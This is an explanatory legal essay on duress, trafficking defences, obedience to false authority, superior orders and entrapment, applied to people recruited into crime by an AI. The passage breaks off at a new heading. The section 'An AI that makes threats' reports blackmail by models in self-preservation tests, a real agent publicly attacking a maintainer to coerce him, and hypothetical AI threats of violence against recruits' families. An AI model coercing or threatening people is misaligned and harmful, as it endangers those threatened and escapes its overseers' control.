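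The main US federal case is the Supreme Court's *Dixon v. United States* (2006). Keshia Dixon bought guns while under indictment and lied on the forms. She said her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she didn't. She argued that she couldn't have had the mens rea because she hadn't acted freely, but the Court pointed out that she still knew she was lying and breaking the law. Duress didn't disprove any element of her offenses, so the trial judge could require her to prove duress.

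The table compares these rules with section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code. The federal column is based on the jury instruction in *Dixon*, which the Supreme Court assumed was correct but did not rule on.

| | England | US federal courts | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of threat | Death or serious injury to the defendant, close family or someone the defendant is responsible for | Death or serious injury | Unlawful force against anyone |
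| Immediacy | Defendant reasonably expects the harm immediately or almost immediately | Threat must be imminent | No fixed limit |
| Chance of escape | No evasive action the defendant could reasonably have taken | No reasonable, legal alternative | One of the circumstances a jury considers |
| Firmness | A person of reasonable firmness might have given in | Fear must be well-grounded | A person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted |
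| Joining criminals | No defense if the defendant should have foreseen threats of violence | No defense if the defendant carelessly got into a situation where coercion was probable | No defense if the defendant did so recklessly; carelessness matters only for offenses of negligence |
| Burden of proof | Prosecutors must disprove duress beyond reasonable doubt | Defendant must show that duress is more likely than not | Prosecutors must disprove duress beyond reasonable doubt |
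| Murder | No defense | Usually no defense | Defense available |

A scam worker who has seen managers torture people for missing targets clearly faces the kind of threat that duress requires. Being locked in may not be enough on its own in England, where the Court of Appeal took the view in *R v Dao* (2012) that a threat of false imprisonment doesn't amount to duress. The Model Penal Code's defense is broader, because its definition of unlawful force includes confinement. An invented debt wouldn't qualify under any of the three tests.

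Lord Bingham, who gave the main speech on duress in *Hasan*, was strict about how soon the threatened violence must follow. In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), two teenage girls lied in court because a gang had threatened to cut them up, and they could see one of its members in the public gallery. The Court of Appeal allowed the defense because the gang could have attacked them in the street that night. Lord Bingham thought this was wrong, since nobody could carry out the threat in the courtroom. He also thought violence threatened for the next day was too remote.

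Read literally, that rule would deny the defense to a scam worker who expects a beating at the next morning's assembly. But Lord Bingham's reason for it was that a delay normally gives people time to escape or go to the police, and a worker behind a guarded wall with no phone can do neither.

The test of reasonable firmness ignores many personal weaknesses. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on duress, *Defences* (2018), a jury can consider age, sex, pregnancy, serious disability and recognized mental illness. Low intelligence and a tendency to give in to pressure don't count unless they result from a mental condition. A planner that deliberately picks timid people may therefore get recruits who obey weak threats and have no defense.

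A person who knowingly took a job in a scam compound would have trouble claiming duress in England, because he loses the defense if he should have foreseen that his employers might threaten violence to make him do anything at all. Under the Model Penal Code, he loses it only if he knew of the danger and ignored it. The difference could decide many cases, because most people who knew about the fraud didn't know about the violence.

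If managers forced a worker to kill someone, an English court would have to convict him of murder, even if they would have killed him for refusing. The House of Lords held in *Howe* that nobody may take an innocent life to save their own. The Model Penal Code's drafters disagreed. *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), an American textbook, quotes their view that it is "hypocritical" to punish people for failing a standard that judges couldn't meet themselves. Many American states still don't allow duress as a defense to murder. The *Maine Revised Statutes*, for example, deny the defense to anyone who kills intentionally or knowingly.

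### The non-punishment principle

Under the *non-punishment principle*, states shouldn't punish trafficking victims for crimes they committed as a direct result of the trafficking. Southeast Asian governments adopted the principle in a 2015 treaty. In June 2025, regional bodies issued a guideline that applies it even to serious crimes such as online scams. But most anti-trafficking laws in the region still don't make it an offense to traffic people into forced crime. OHCHR has called on governments to write the principle into law, according to UN Geneva (2026).

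The UK Parliament did this for England and Wales in section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015, which the Court of Appeal's *Charlotte Finch v R* (2026) quotes in full. An adult has a defense if three conditions are met:

- Someone or something compelled the person to commit the offense.
- The compulsion resulted from slavery or from exploitation connected with trafficking.
- A reasonable person in the same situation, of the same age and sex and with any illness or disability the defendant has, would have had no realistic alternative.

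Section 45 goes further than duress because the compulsion can come from a person's circumstances, without a threat of violence. A child doesn't need to show compulsion, only that the offense was a direct consequence of slavery or exploitation and that a reasonable child in the same position would have done the same. Model directions for English juries include the example of a 16-year-old who grows cannabis because an agent says he owes £16,000 and threatens to have him deported. He couldn't plead duress, but section 45 might protect him. As with duress, prosecutors must disprove the defense.

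Charlotte Finch was 15 when she began helping Alexander Mullings smuggle drugs into prisons. The Court of Appeal held in April 2026 that a child counts as forced into labor only if she acted under pressure, but that the pressure can be weaker than compulsion. It still upheld her convictions, because there was little evidence that Mullings had pressured her and the jury was sure that a reasonable girl with her mental health problems would not have done what she did.

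Section 45 doesn't apply to a long list of serious offenses, including murder, manslaughter, kidnapping, robbery, arson and trafficking itself. Fraud isn't on the list, so if an English court tried the scam workers, section 45 could protect them for defrauding people, but perhaps not for recruiting their replacements, which might count as trafficking. Duress covers some crimes that section 45 doesn't, so someone forced at gunpoint to burn down a warehouse can plead duress even though section 45 excludes arson.

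### An AI that makes threats

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how AI systems from several developers behaved when their goals or continued operation were under threat. In one fictional scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers had deliberately left the models to choose between failure and harm.

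Later Claude models blackmail people far less often in these tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blamed the earlier results mainly on safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which hadn't prepared the models to act on their own. When they trained a model on examples of good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehavior in the tests fell to about zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came close to zero after training on scenarios similar to the tests, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

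AI agents have also tried to coerce people outside of experiments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer to pressure him into accepting its code, which he had rejected.

A recruit who commits a crime because an AI threatens to expose his affair has no defense under any of the three tests, but he might have one if the AI also threatens to have him killed. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a cocaine smuggler said that he had money troubles and that a gang had threatened to reveal his homosexuality and to kill him. The Court of Appeal held that he could rely on duress if he wouldn't have acted without the death threats, even if they weren't his only reason.

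An AI could make a threat of violence credible by using other recruits. Suppose it sends a man a photograph, taken a minute earlier, of his daughter leaving school, and says the photographer will stab her unless the father unlocks a warehouse gate now. The photographer may be a tasker who knows nothing about the threat, but the father could still have a defense, because he needs only a genuine and reasonable belief that the threat is real.

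It probably doesn't matter to a duress defense that the threat came from software. *Duress of circumstances?* (2005), a New Zealand legal commentary, notes that Lord Bingham put dangers of non-human origin under the separate defense of necessity. But English courts recognize "duress of circumstances", which covers such dangers, and apply much the same test to it as to duress by threats. Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code doesn't specify who must make the threat, and a father who fears that a man will stab his daughter fears unlawful force in the ordinary sense, even if software made the threat.

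Section 45 is harder to apply when the exploiter is an AI. The slavery and trafficking offenses it depends on require a "person" to exploit the victim or arrange the victim's travel. If an AI trapped someone through debts and threats without a human accomplice, the victim might have no defense under section 45.

For duress to be a defense in England, the AI must also have demanded a particular crime. In *R v Cole* (1994), a man robbed several building societies because a loan shark had threatened him and his girlfriend. The Court of Appeal refused him the defense because the lender had demanded money, not robberies. A recruit would have the same problem if an AI told him to find £5,000 by Friday and left the method to him.

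A recruit who took what looked like an innocent errand could still plead duress if the AI later threatened him. But the men who burned the warehouse in Leyton knew they were working for criminals. If their employers had threatened them when they tried to back out, an English jury could well have decided that they should have foreseen the threats.

### Going to the police

An AI can respond to disobedience within seconds, but whether its threat is immediate depends on who or what will carry it out. The father has no time to get help if a man with a knife is standing beside his daughter, but he has plenty if the AI says that someone will attack her next week. An AI that controlled the car he was riding in could threaten immediate harm without anyone's help.

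The English case closest to a recruit under remote control is the Court of Appeal's *R v Batchelor* (2013). William Batchelor, a property developer, obtained almost £675,000 in false tax refunds. He said that armed men had beaten him, shown him a photograph of his children and given him a mobile phone, and that a man named John then called almost every day to repeat the threats. The judges held that even if all this was true, he had no defense, because he could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years, though he said he had been too frightened to do so. The same reasoning would have ruled out the defense if John had been an AI.

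Unlike a worker in a scam compound, a recruit living at home usually has a chance to get help. An AI could make this harder by monitoring his phone and warning him that it would know if he called the police. That might give him a defense of duress for a crime he committed within the next twenty minutes, but hardly for errands he ran over a week, since he could have left the phone at home and walked to a police station.

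A recruit claiming duress would have a better chance in New Jersey than in New York. LexPlug's *State v. Toscano* summarizes a 1977 decision in which New Jersey's highest court stopped requiring an imminent threat and said juries should consider the defendant's whole situation, including whether police protection was realistic. A recruit could argue that the police can't guard his family forever against an AI that can hire another attacker whenever they arrest one. That argument would probably fail in New York, where the statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Duress*, still requires a threat of "imminent" force.

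## The strip-search hoax calls and obedience to false authority

The duress defense protects people who commit crimes because they fear violence. On April 9, 2004, a man telephoned a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and told the staff he was a police officer. On his instructions, an assistant manager detained an 18-year-old employee for more than three hours, and the assistant manager's fiancé sexually assaulted the employee.

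The Kentucky Court of Appeals' *McDonald's Corporation vs. Ogborn (Louise), et al* (2009) sets out the facts. The caller told the assistant manager, Donna Summers, that an employee had stolen a purse, and his description seemed to Summers to fit Louise Ogborn. Summers told Ogborn that she could be searched in the office or be arrested and searched at the police station. Summers then took Ogborn's clothes and phone, as the caller directed, and left her with an apron.

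When Summers had to get back to work, the caller asked for a man to guard Ogborn. A cook, Jason Bradley, spoke to the caller, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable, and walked out. The caller then had Summers send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who didn't work there. Nix obeyed the caller for nearly two hours, hitting Ogborn and then sexually assaulting her. Summers learned of this only later. Ogborn objected throughout and asked to leave. The call ended after a maintenance worker, Tom Simms, and several others recognized it as a fraud.

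### The people who obeyed and the man accused of calling

Nix pleaded guilty to sexual abuse, sexual misconduct and unlawful imprisonment. He received five years in prison under a deal that required him to testify against the alleged caller, according to ABC News' *Man Gets 5 Years for Role in Fast-Food Strip Search Ploy* (2006). Nix's lawyer blamed his low IQ, his psychological makeup and his girlfriend's request for help. The judge found it "absolutely amazing" that anyone could do such things because of a phone call. Summers entered an *Alford plea* to misdemeanor unlawful imprisonment, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received a year's probation.

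Investigators traced the phone card to a Florida prison guard, David Stewart. Prosecutors charged him with impersonating a police officer and soliciting sodomy and sexual abuse, but a jury acquitted him on all charges on October 31, 2006 (Associated Press, 2006). WHAS11's *The highly publicized strip-search hoax that stunned a Kentucky community* reports that there was no recording of the caller's voice and that no witness had seen Stewart make the call. No court has convicted anyone of making the call.

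An investigator working for a fast-food chain documented about 70 such calls around the country. CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer* describes different legal outcomes for the people who obeyed them. A jury in South Dakota acquitted a restaurant manager of kidnapping and rape, while a manager in Texas paid a $500 fine for illegal restraint. Police in Massachusetts charged none of the managers involved because they "felt they were victims, too."

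Ogborn and Summers both sued McDonald's. In 2007 a jury awarded Ogborn about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, and Summers $100,000 and $1 million. It divided the fault equally between McDonald's and the unknown caller. There was evidence that the company's lawyers knew of more than thirty successful hoaxes at its restaurants and that managers had received no warning. According to ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, the company maintained that it had given guidance on hoax calls and that its manual forbade staff to search anyone. The appeal judges upheld Ogborn's award but cut Summers's punitive damages to $400,000, according to ABA Journal's *Appeals Court OKs $5M in Punitives for Victim of Phone Hoax*. McDonald's settled the case in 2010.

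Summers was convicted for detaining Ogborn, but a jury also found that she was a victim of the same call and that she had not been negligent. The appeal judges explained that the negligence finding did not excuse intentional acts, including detaining Ogborn.

### If the caller had been a police officer

Summers later said she "honestly thought he was a police officer," in ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006). Her belief was a mistake of fact, and its legal effect depends on what she and Nix would have been guilty of if the caller had been a police officer.

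A manager who holds a suspected thief for a few minutes until the police arrive usually commits no crime, so Summers had a fair defense to that part of the charge. The strip search is harder to defend, because even a real officer would have had no power to order a restaurant manager to conduct one over the phone. But Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Execution of public duty* (2025) justifies a person's conduct if they believe it is required or authorized to assist a public officer, even if the officer exceeded his authority. The focus on the defendant's belief favors Summers, though a prosecutor would reply that the statute applies only if there was a real officer. Summers and Nix both gave up their right to a trial, so no jury considered the point.

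Nix had a much weaker defense. No police officer can authorize a sexual assault, so his act would have been a crime even if the caller had really been an officer. Nix also knew that Ogborn was objecting. He could claim only that he thought an officer's orders made the assault lawful, but that would be a mistake of law, and few jurors would believe he thought so.

### Superior orders

Nix's best argument was that he had obeyed someone in authority. Defendants in war crimes trials have often made the same argument, and the law on it is most developed there.

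The Allies who tried the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg excluded the defense of superior orders in advance. Article 8 of the tribunal's charter, reprinted in *Nuremberg Charter excerpts*, provides that a superior's order "shall not free" a defendant "from responsibility" but may reduce his punishment. The tribunal added in its judgment that the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible," which brings the question close to duress.

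The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), is slightly more generous. Article 33, which *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* quotes in full, applies to orders from a government or from a military or civilian superior. A person who obeyed such an order is still responsible for the crime unless all three of these conditions are met:

1. The person had a legal obligation to obey.
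2. The person didn't know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defense applies mainly to war crimes. Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, by the German diplomat Fin-Jasper Langmack, describes the provision as a compromise between states that wanted no such defense and states, led by the United States, that worried about their own soldiers.

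An Israeli court described a manifestly unlawful order as one with a black flag flying above it. American military law uses a similar standard. Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, said his captain had ordered the killings. A military appeals court upheld his murder conviction in 1973 because a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that an order to kill unresisting civilians was unlawful.

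The ICC first considered Article 33 in 2024, in the trial of Al Hassan, who had served in the police force of an armed group that ruled Timbuktu. The judges found that his lawyers had done nothing to substantiate the defense. They also said the defense protects only people who commit a crime, not those who assist one. Langmack criticizes this limit because a soldier who arranges transport from a distant office may find it harder to see that an order is criminal than the soldier who fires the gun. A recruit who performs one small step of a plan may have the same difficulty.

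In *Guidance Orders, Coercive Orders*, Vallini (2026) argues that orders both guide and coerce people. They guide by giving clear rules in a confusing situation and letting people shift responsibility to whoever is in charge. They coerce through the habit of discipline or the fear of punishment. Guidance can cause a mistake of fact or law, and coercion can amount to duress. Vallini thinks Article 33 also makes some allowance for the near-automatic obedience that armies train into people.

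Article 33 would not have helped anyone who obeyed the hoax caller, even if it had applied to ordinary crimes. Its first condition requires a real legal obligation to obey, and nobody is legally obliged to obey an impostor. For the same reason, a soldier who receives a forged order from an AI that has broken into the command system could not use Article 33 and would have to rely on the ordinary rules about mistakes of fact.

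### An employer's orders

Employees have no equivalent of Article 33 in ordinary criminal law. Section 2.10 of the Model Penal Code gives a defense to members of the armed services who obey an order they don't know to be unlawful, but not to employees who obey a boss. The difference is easy to justify, because a soldier can go to prison for disobeying and an army can't function if its members debate every order. An employee has a duty to follow only lawful instructions, and can resign.

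Betty Vinson, an accountant at the telephone company WorldCom, objected when her superiors told her to make false entries that hid the company's costs. She considered resigning but stayed and made the entries. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy and securities fraud, and in 2005 a judge sentenced her to five months in prison and five months of home detention. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, was sentenced to 25 years. The orders she received, her minor role and her cooperation with prosecutors reduced her sentence but did not give her a defense to the charges.

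An order can lead to an acquittal if it caused an honest mistake. In *R v James* (1837), a case about workers who had blocked an airway in a mine, the judge said that a servant who honestly believes his master has the right to give such an order is not guilty, even if the master knows he has no such right. Orders also matter when the charge is based on carelessness. In *R v Trainer* (1864), a manslaughter case about a railway accident, the judge said that a subordinate may rely on a superior's directions unless they are obviously improper or unlawful.

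### Milgram's experiments

The judge in Nix's case was amazed that anyone would obey a voice on the phone. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had shown forty years earlier that many people will obey someone who appears to be in charge. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes his first published experiment, for which he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 at Yale. Each man played a "teacher" and believed the "learner" was another volunteer, but the learner was an actor. The teacher had to give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, using 30 switches that went up to 450 volts, though the shocks were not real. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, with phrases like "The experiment requires that you continue."

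Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the last switch, a result that *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) also reports. Milgram then varied the conditions, and the table gives some of the results from his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*.

| Condition | Share who obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Volunteer does a minor task while someone else gives the shocks | 92.5% |
| Learner is in another room and bangs on the wall | 65% |
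| Learner is in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 21% |
| An apparently ordinary volunteer gives the orders | 20% |
| Two fellow "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0% |

The first row matters most for plans that someone has split into errands. Almost everyone carried on when somebody else pressed the switch.

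The hoax calls need not conflict with the telephone result, because a caller can keep trying until somebody obeys. If one person in five would obey a voice on the phone, a caller who tries ten restaurants has an 89% chance of reaching at least one person who obeys. The 70 or so documented calls therefore don't show that most managers would have obeyed. In Mount Washington alone, Bradley and Simms both refused.

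Obedience also depends heavily on the setting. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, an unknown "doctor" phoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to do so when a researcher stopped them. But when Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a familiar drug and let nurses consult colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply.

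Later researchers have repeated part of Milgram's experiment, usually stopping at 150 volts to spare the volunteers. Jerry Burger found in 2009 that 70% were willing to go past that point, compared with 82.5% in a similar version of Milgram's experiment. Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 90% of 80 people in Poland pressed all ten switches as asked.

Milgram's figures should be treated with caution. According to *Human participants in AI research* (2023), archives show that he did not tell all his volunteers the truth afterward, though he insisted that he had. Some volunteers also suspected that the shocks were fake, and those who believed they were real seem to have been more likely to stop. It is also unclear whether the volunteers were simply following orders. In Burger's study, nobody carried on after the experimenter said they had no other choice, the prompt that sounded most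 like an order. Appeals to the needs of the experiment worked better, so people responded more to what Vallini calls guidance than to coercion.

These findings are a good argument for lighter sentences. If most people would have done what a defendant did, the crime is weaker evidence of a bad character. But the findings don't support an acquittal. Milgram's volunteers could have walked out without penalty, and about a third refused to finish. Courts also have a reason to punish obedience even if it is common, because people who know they will be held responsible may be more willing to refuse.

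### Instructions from a machine

Researchers have tested whether people obey machines as they obey people. Cormier and colleagues (2013) had participants rename computer files, a job so dull that most soon wanted to stop, while either a man or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Twelve of the 14 people supervised by the man continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 6 of the 13 supervised by the robot. When Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a robot in charge of a shortened version of Milgram's experiment, about 90% of participants obeyed it, as many as obeyed a person. Both studies were small, and the file-renaming task did not involve harming anyone.

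In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Leib and colleagues had more than 1,500 people roll a die in private and report the result, paying them more for higher numbers. Some first read advice that encouraged lying, written either by people or by a language model. This advice made them more dishonest, and the AI's advice had as much effect as the human advice, even when they knew an AI had written it. Advice to be honest had no effect.

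In four experiments with 1,701 participants, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI. If that explanation is right, the difference may shrink as AI systems talk more like people, and it would disappear if the AI successfully pretended to be human.

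The two results are compatible, because people may resist an AI that orders them to do something wrong but welcome one that gives them a reason to do what already pays. An AI trying to recruit people would then do better to advise them than to command them. Alternatively, it could claim to be a police officer, as the hoax caller did.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested a different situation, in which participants gave the instructions and a machine carried them out. When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% of the reports were honest. When they could set a machine a vague goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% of them were honest. This shows that an AI can make it easier for users to cheat without explicitly asking it to. It doesn't show that people do what an AI tells them, and the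 person who delegates is in the legal position of a planner rather than a recruit.

### A driver and a warehouse worker

Millions of people already take instructions from software that assigns their work, times it and scores them. They may depend on that software for their whole income, unlike a tasker who takes a one-off job.

Suppose a fleet's app offers an American truck driver another load after he has driven for 11 hours, the daily limit under federal rules, and gives him less work if he declines. If he accepts, he breaks the rule himself, and the app's offer is no defense. He can't plead duress either, because he faces only a loss of work, not death or injury. If he falls asleep and kills someone, prosecutors could charge him with homicide and use his driving hours as evidence that he knew the risk.

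But the law gives him more help in refusing than it gives most workers. Companies may not threaten to withhold work to make a truck driver break safety rules. Another federal statute protects drivers, including independent contractors, who refuse to drive illegally. In *TransAm Trucking v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), a driver was stranded in freezing weather with no heat and a trailer whose brakes had frozen. His supervisor told him to drag the trailer or stay with it. He unhitched it and drove off to get warm, and the company fired him. A federal appeals court upheld a ruling in his favor.

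The rule against threats applies only if the driver has said that the job would break the rules. He can easily tell a dispatcher this, but an app may offer him only "accept" and "decline." In that case, he should send the company his objection another way and keep a copy.

Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner displays an instruction to put new dates on packs of chicken that expire today. If a note on the screen says the supplier misprinted the dates, and she believes it, she has made an honest mistake and isn't guilty of fraud. If there is no explanation and she knows the old dates are right, she is knowingly helping to deceive customers. In England, suspicion may be enough, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers a person who dishonestly makes a statement knowing that it "might be" untrue.

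If she refuses and loses her job, her rights depend on where she works. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), an English court held that a garage had unfairly dismissed a driver for refusing to go along with false records of the diesel he had taken. Most American employers can fire people without giving a reason, but many states make an exception for workers who refuse to break the law. The Texas version, from *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), is narrow. A deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump dirty water into the sea, and the court held that he could win only if his refusal was the sole reason. That would be very hard to prove if the decision was based on software that combines dozens of measurements into one score. Contractors usually can't use these rules.

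A European Union directive on platform work addresses part of this problem. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and gives the worker a right to an explanation. It covers contractors as well as employees, and member states had to put it into national law by December 2, 2026. A company could still let its software offer a driver worse jobs, unless the loss is serious enough to count as equivalent to a suspension.

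An employer who knows about the unlawful instruction can be guilty too. In *R v Robert Millar (Contractors) Ltd* (1970), a company and its managing director sent out a truck with a tire they knew was dangerous. The tire burst and people died. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions as accomplices to the driver's offense of causing death by dangerous driving.

That kind of liability requires knowledge, so it fails if the software generated the instruction and no manager knew of it. Safety offenses cover some of these cases. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a British employer must protect workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone intended harm. The Act also requires employees to take reasonable care of other people, so it can apply to the worker. In California, a 2021 law forbids warehouse quotas that stop workers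 from taking breaks or following safety rules, whether a manager or a program sets them.

The experiments suggest that some workers would refuse. But nobody in Lanz and colleagues' experiments stood to lose their livelihood, and a worker may see an instruction on a company device as coming from the company rather than from an AI. Seeing someone else refuse was one of the things that most reduced obedience in Milgram's experiments, and app-managed drivers rarely see this because they work alone. If enough drivers complain, their employer can no longer say that it didn't know. The Kentucky jury ordered McDonald's to pay punitive damages because it knew about the hoax calls and had failed to prepare its staff for them.

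## Jacobson v. United States and crimes induced by someone else

Two US government agencies wrote to Keith Jacobson under invented names for more than two years, until he broke the law. Nobody gave him orders or threatened him. Jacobson was a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer who supported his elderly father. In February 1984 he ordered two magazines from a California bookstore, and they turned out to contain photographs of naked boys, some not yet in their teens. Ordering them was legal at the time. Three months later Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children through the mail, and that same month postal inspectors found his name on the bookstore's mailing list.

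The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) describes how a postal inspector wrote to Jacobson in January 1985 as the "American Hedonist Society" and enclosed a questionnaire about his sexual tastes, which he filled in. The inspectors then left him alone for over a year, until a new employee came across his name in a file. He then received letters from a fictitious research company and a fictitious lobbying group for sexual freedom. An inspector also became his pen pal, "Carl Long", and used *mirroring*, claiming to share whatever interests Jacobson expressed. Jacobson wrote to Long twice and then stopped.

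In 1987 the Customs Service sent Jacobson a brochure for illegal photographs. He placed an order, which never arrived. The Postal Service then wrote to him posing as a foreign trading company, complaining of censorship and "hysterical nonsense" about pornography. He ordered a magazine from its catalog, and agents arrested him when it was delivered. They found the two magazines from 1984 and the government's mailings in his house, but nothing else to suggest that he collected such material.

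### Why the conviction fell

A jury convicted Jacobson, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Because prosecutors accepted that the government had induced the crime, they had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was *predisposed* to commit it before agents first approached him.

Justice White, writing for the majority, thought no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Jacobson was predisposed to commit the crime before the government began investigating him. His 1984 order was legal when he placed it, and it didn't show that he would break a later law against such purchases, since most people obey laws they disagree with. His replies to the letters revealed his tastes and politics, but not a willingness to commit a crime. He ordered promptly in 1987, but by then the government had spent more than two years persuading him that he had,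 or ought to have, a right to the material. White added that an entrapment defense would probably have failed if agents had offered Jacobson the catalog at the start and he had promptly ordered from it.

Justice O'Connor pointed out in dissent that Jacobson had two chances to buy illegal material, took both, and said he would order more. Nobody had begged him, and he could have thrown the letters away. She also accused the majority of changing the time at which courts judge a defendant's disposition. In her view, earlier cases had judged it when agents first suggested the crime, not when they first made contact.

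O'Connor was right that Jacobson never resisted. But the letters had made it impossible to know what he would have done without them. Prosecutors had the burden of proof, so that doubt counted in his favor.

### Three ways to control police temptation

White applied the *subjective test* of entrapment, which federal courts and most states use. The test requires that the government induced the crime and that the defendant was not predisposed to commit it. The Supreme Court first adopted the defense in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), in which an undercover agent repeatedly asked a man for illegal liquor, appealing to him as a fellow war veteran. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for addiction. The informer pretended to be suffering from withdrawal and begged until Sherman got him drugs.

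The rival *objective test* also goes back to *Sorrells*, as Allen et al. (1999) explain. A court using it ignores the defendant's predisposition and looks only at what the agents did. Under section 2.13 of the Model Penal Code, agents entrap someone if their methods create a substantial risk that people who weren't ready to commit the offense will commit it. The Code doesn't allow the defense when the charge is for injuring or threatening a third party. ChanRobles' *Entrapment* lists four Supreme Court opinions that favored the objective test. None was a majority opinion, but some states have adopted the test.

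Jacobson might have lost under the objective test, because most people would have thrown the letters away. A test based on how people in general would react gives little protection against an approach designed for one person.

Entrapment is not a defense in England. The House of Lords held in *R v Looseley* (2001) that the remedy is to *stay* (halt) the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. In that case, Nicholls (2001) based this power on the courts' duty to stop state agents from misusing the courts to oppress citizens. Police may offer someone an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime, but may not lure or pressure them into one they wouldn't otherwise have committed. Police also normally need grounds to suspect the person, or at least the place where they set the trap.

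Looseley had sold heroin to an undercover officer three times, and his conviction stood. In a case decided with his, officers had won a man over with cheap contraband cigarettes before asking him for heroin, and the Lords agreed that the trial judge had been entitled to halt the prosecution.

### When a private person does the tempting

Jacobson would have had no defense if a private person had sent him the same letters and a genuine magazine. Posner (1986), in *United States v. Manzella*, explained why for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. An undercover agent wanted to buy a kilogram of cocaine from a man named Rizzo, who asked Manzella to help find it. Manzella said he had helped out of friendship. Posner replied that "private entrapment" is just another name for soliciting a crime, and that someone who gives in to a solicitation is guilty. He reasoned that all crime involves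 giving in to some temptation, and wrote, "Cause and responsibility are not synonyms." Another federal appeals court had already refused, in *U.S. v. Perl*, to extend the entrapment defense to cases where the government played no part.

The Court of Appeal reached a similar result in England. A man who ran a group called Predator Hunters posed online as a 14-year-old girl, and someone using the defendant's phone arranged to meet her for sex. The trial judge halted the prosecution, reasoning that a private "internet police force" should follow the same rules as the real one. Burnett (2018), in *R v TL*, reversed that decision because *Looseley* concerns misuse of state power, which a private sting does not involve. He left open a rare exception for private misconduct so gross that relying on the evidence would compromise the court's integrity. This case fell far short of that exception because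 the phone's user had "made all the running".

These decisions rest on two reasons. First, courts use the doctrine to discipline the state. Acquitting Jacobson discourages postal inspectors from running such operations again, whereas a drug gang would welcome a defense for its recruits. Second, the tempted person still chose to commit the crime.

The second reason creates a difficulty for supporters of the subjective test that Yaffe (2005), in *The Government Beguiled Me*, calls the "problem of private entrapment". If a strong temptation makes a person less blameworthy, it should do so whoever offers it. If temptation doesn't reduce blame, Jacobson was as guilty as any other buyer, and the court overturned his conviction only because the government had behaved badly. English law avoids the problem by openly basing the remedy on the state's conduct.

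### The dentist and the farmer

In *United States v. Hollingsworth*, Posner (1994) offered a different reason for acquitting people the government has tempted. Pickard, an Arkansas orthodontist, and Hollingsworth, a farmer, had set up as international bankers. They had no relevant experience and no customers. When their money ran low, they advertised a banking license from Grenada for sale in *USA Today*. The only person who answered was a customs agent posing as a criminal with cash to hide. Over several months the two men moved $200,000 of the government's money for him, and a jury convicted them of money laundering.

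The full Seventh Circuit ordered the acquittal of Pickard and Hollingsworth. Posner held that predisposition is more than willingness. The defendant's training, experience, occupation or acquaintances must also put him in a position where, if the government had not induced him to commit the crime, probably "some criminal would have done so". A corrupt official can expect real bribes, so arresting him prevents real crimes. Posner contrasted him with someone whose arrest protects nobody, a man who would happily forge money but has no idea how until the government buys him a printer, shows him how to use it and hires his staff. The two men were "objectively harmless", because no real criminal would have done business with them.

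Judge Coffey objected that *Jacobson* doesn't mention a defendant's position. He also thought the two men were less innocent than Posner suggested, because Pickard was the first to propose breaking up the cash to avoid reporting rules and later patted the agent down for a recording device. The legal scholar McAdams noted that other courts had struggled with Posner's rule but rarely settled whether to follow it. The Ninth Circuit rejected it. A Fifth Circuit panel relied on it to throw out a money laundering conviction, but the full court set that ruling aside without deciding whether Posner was right.

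Posner's argument doesn't help people tempted by real criminals. If Pickard had laundered a cartel's money, he would have done real harm, and the cartel's approach would have proved that a criminal was willing to use him. Posner even suggested that a recruit who claims the fee was irresistible is arguing for a heavier sentence, to offset the temptation.

### A tempter that doesn't lose the file

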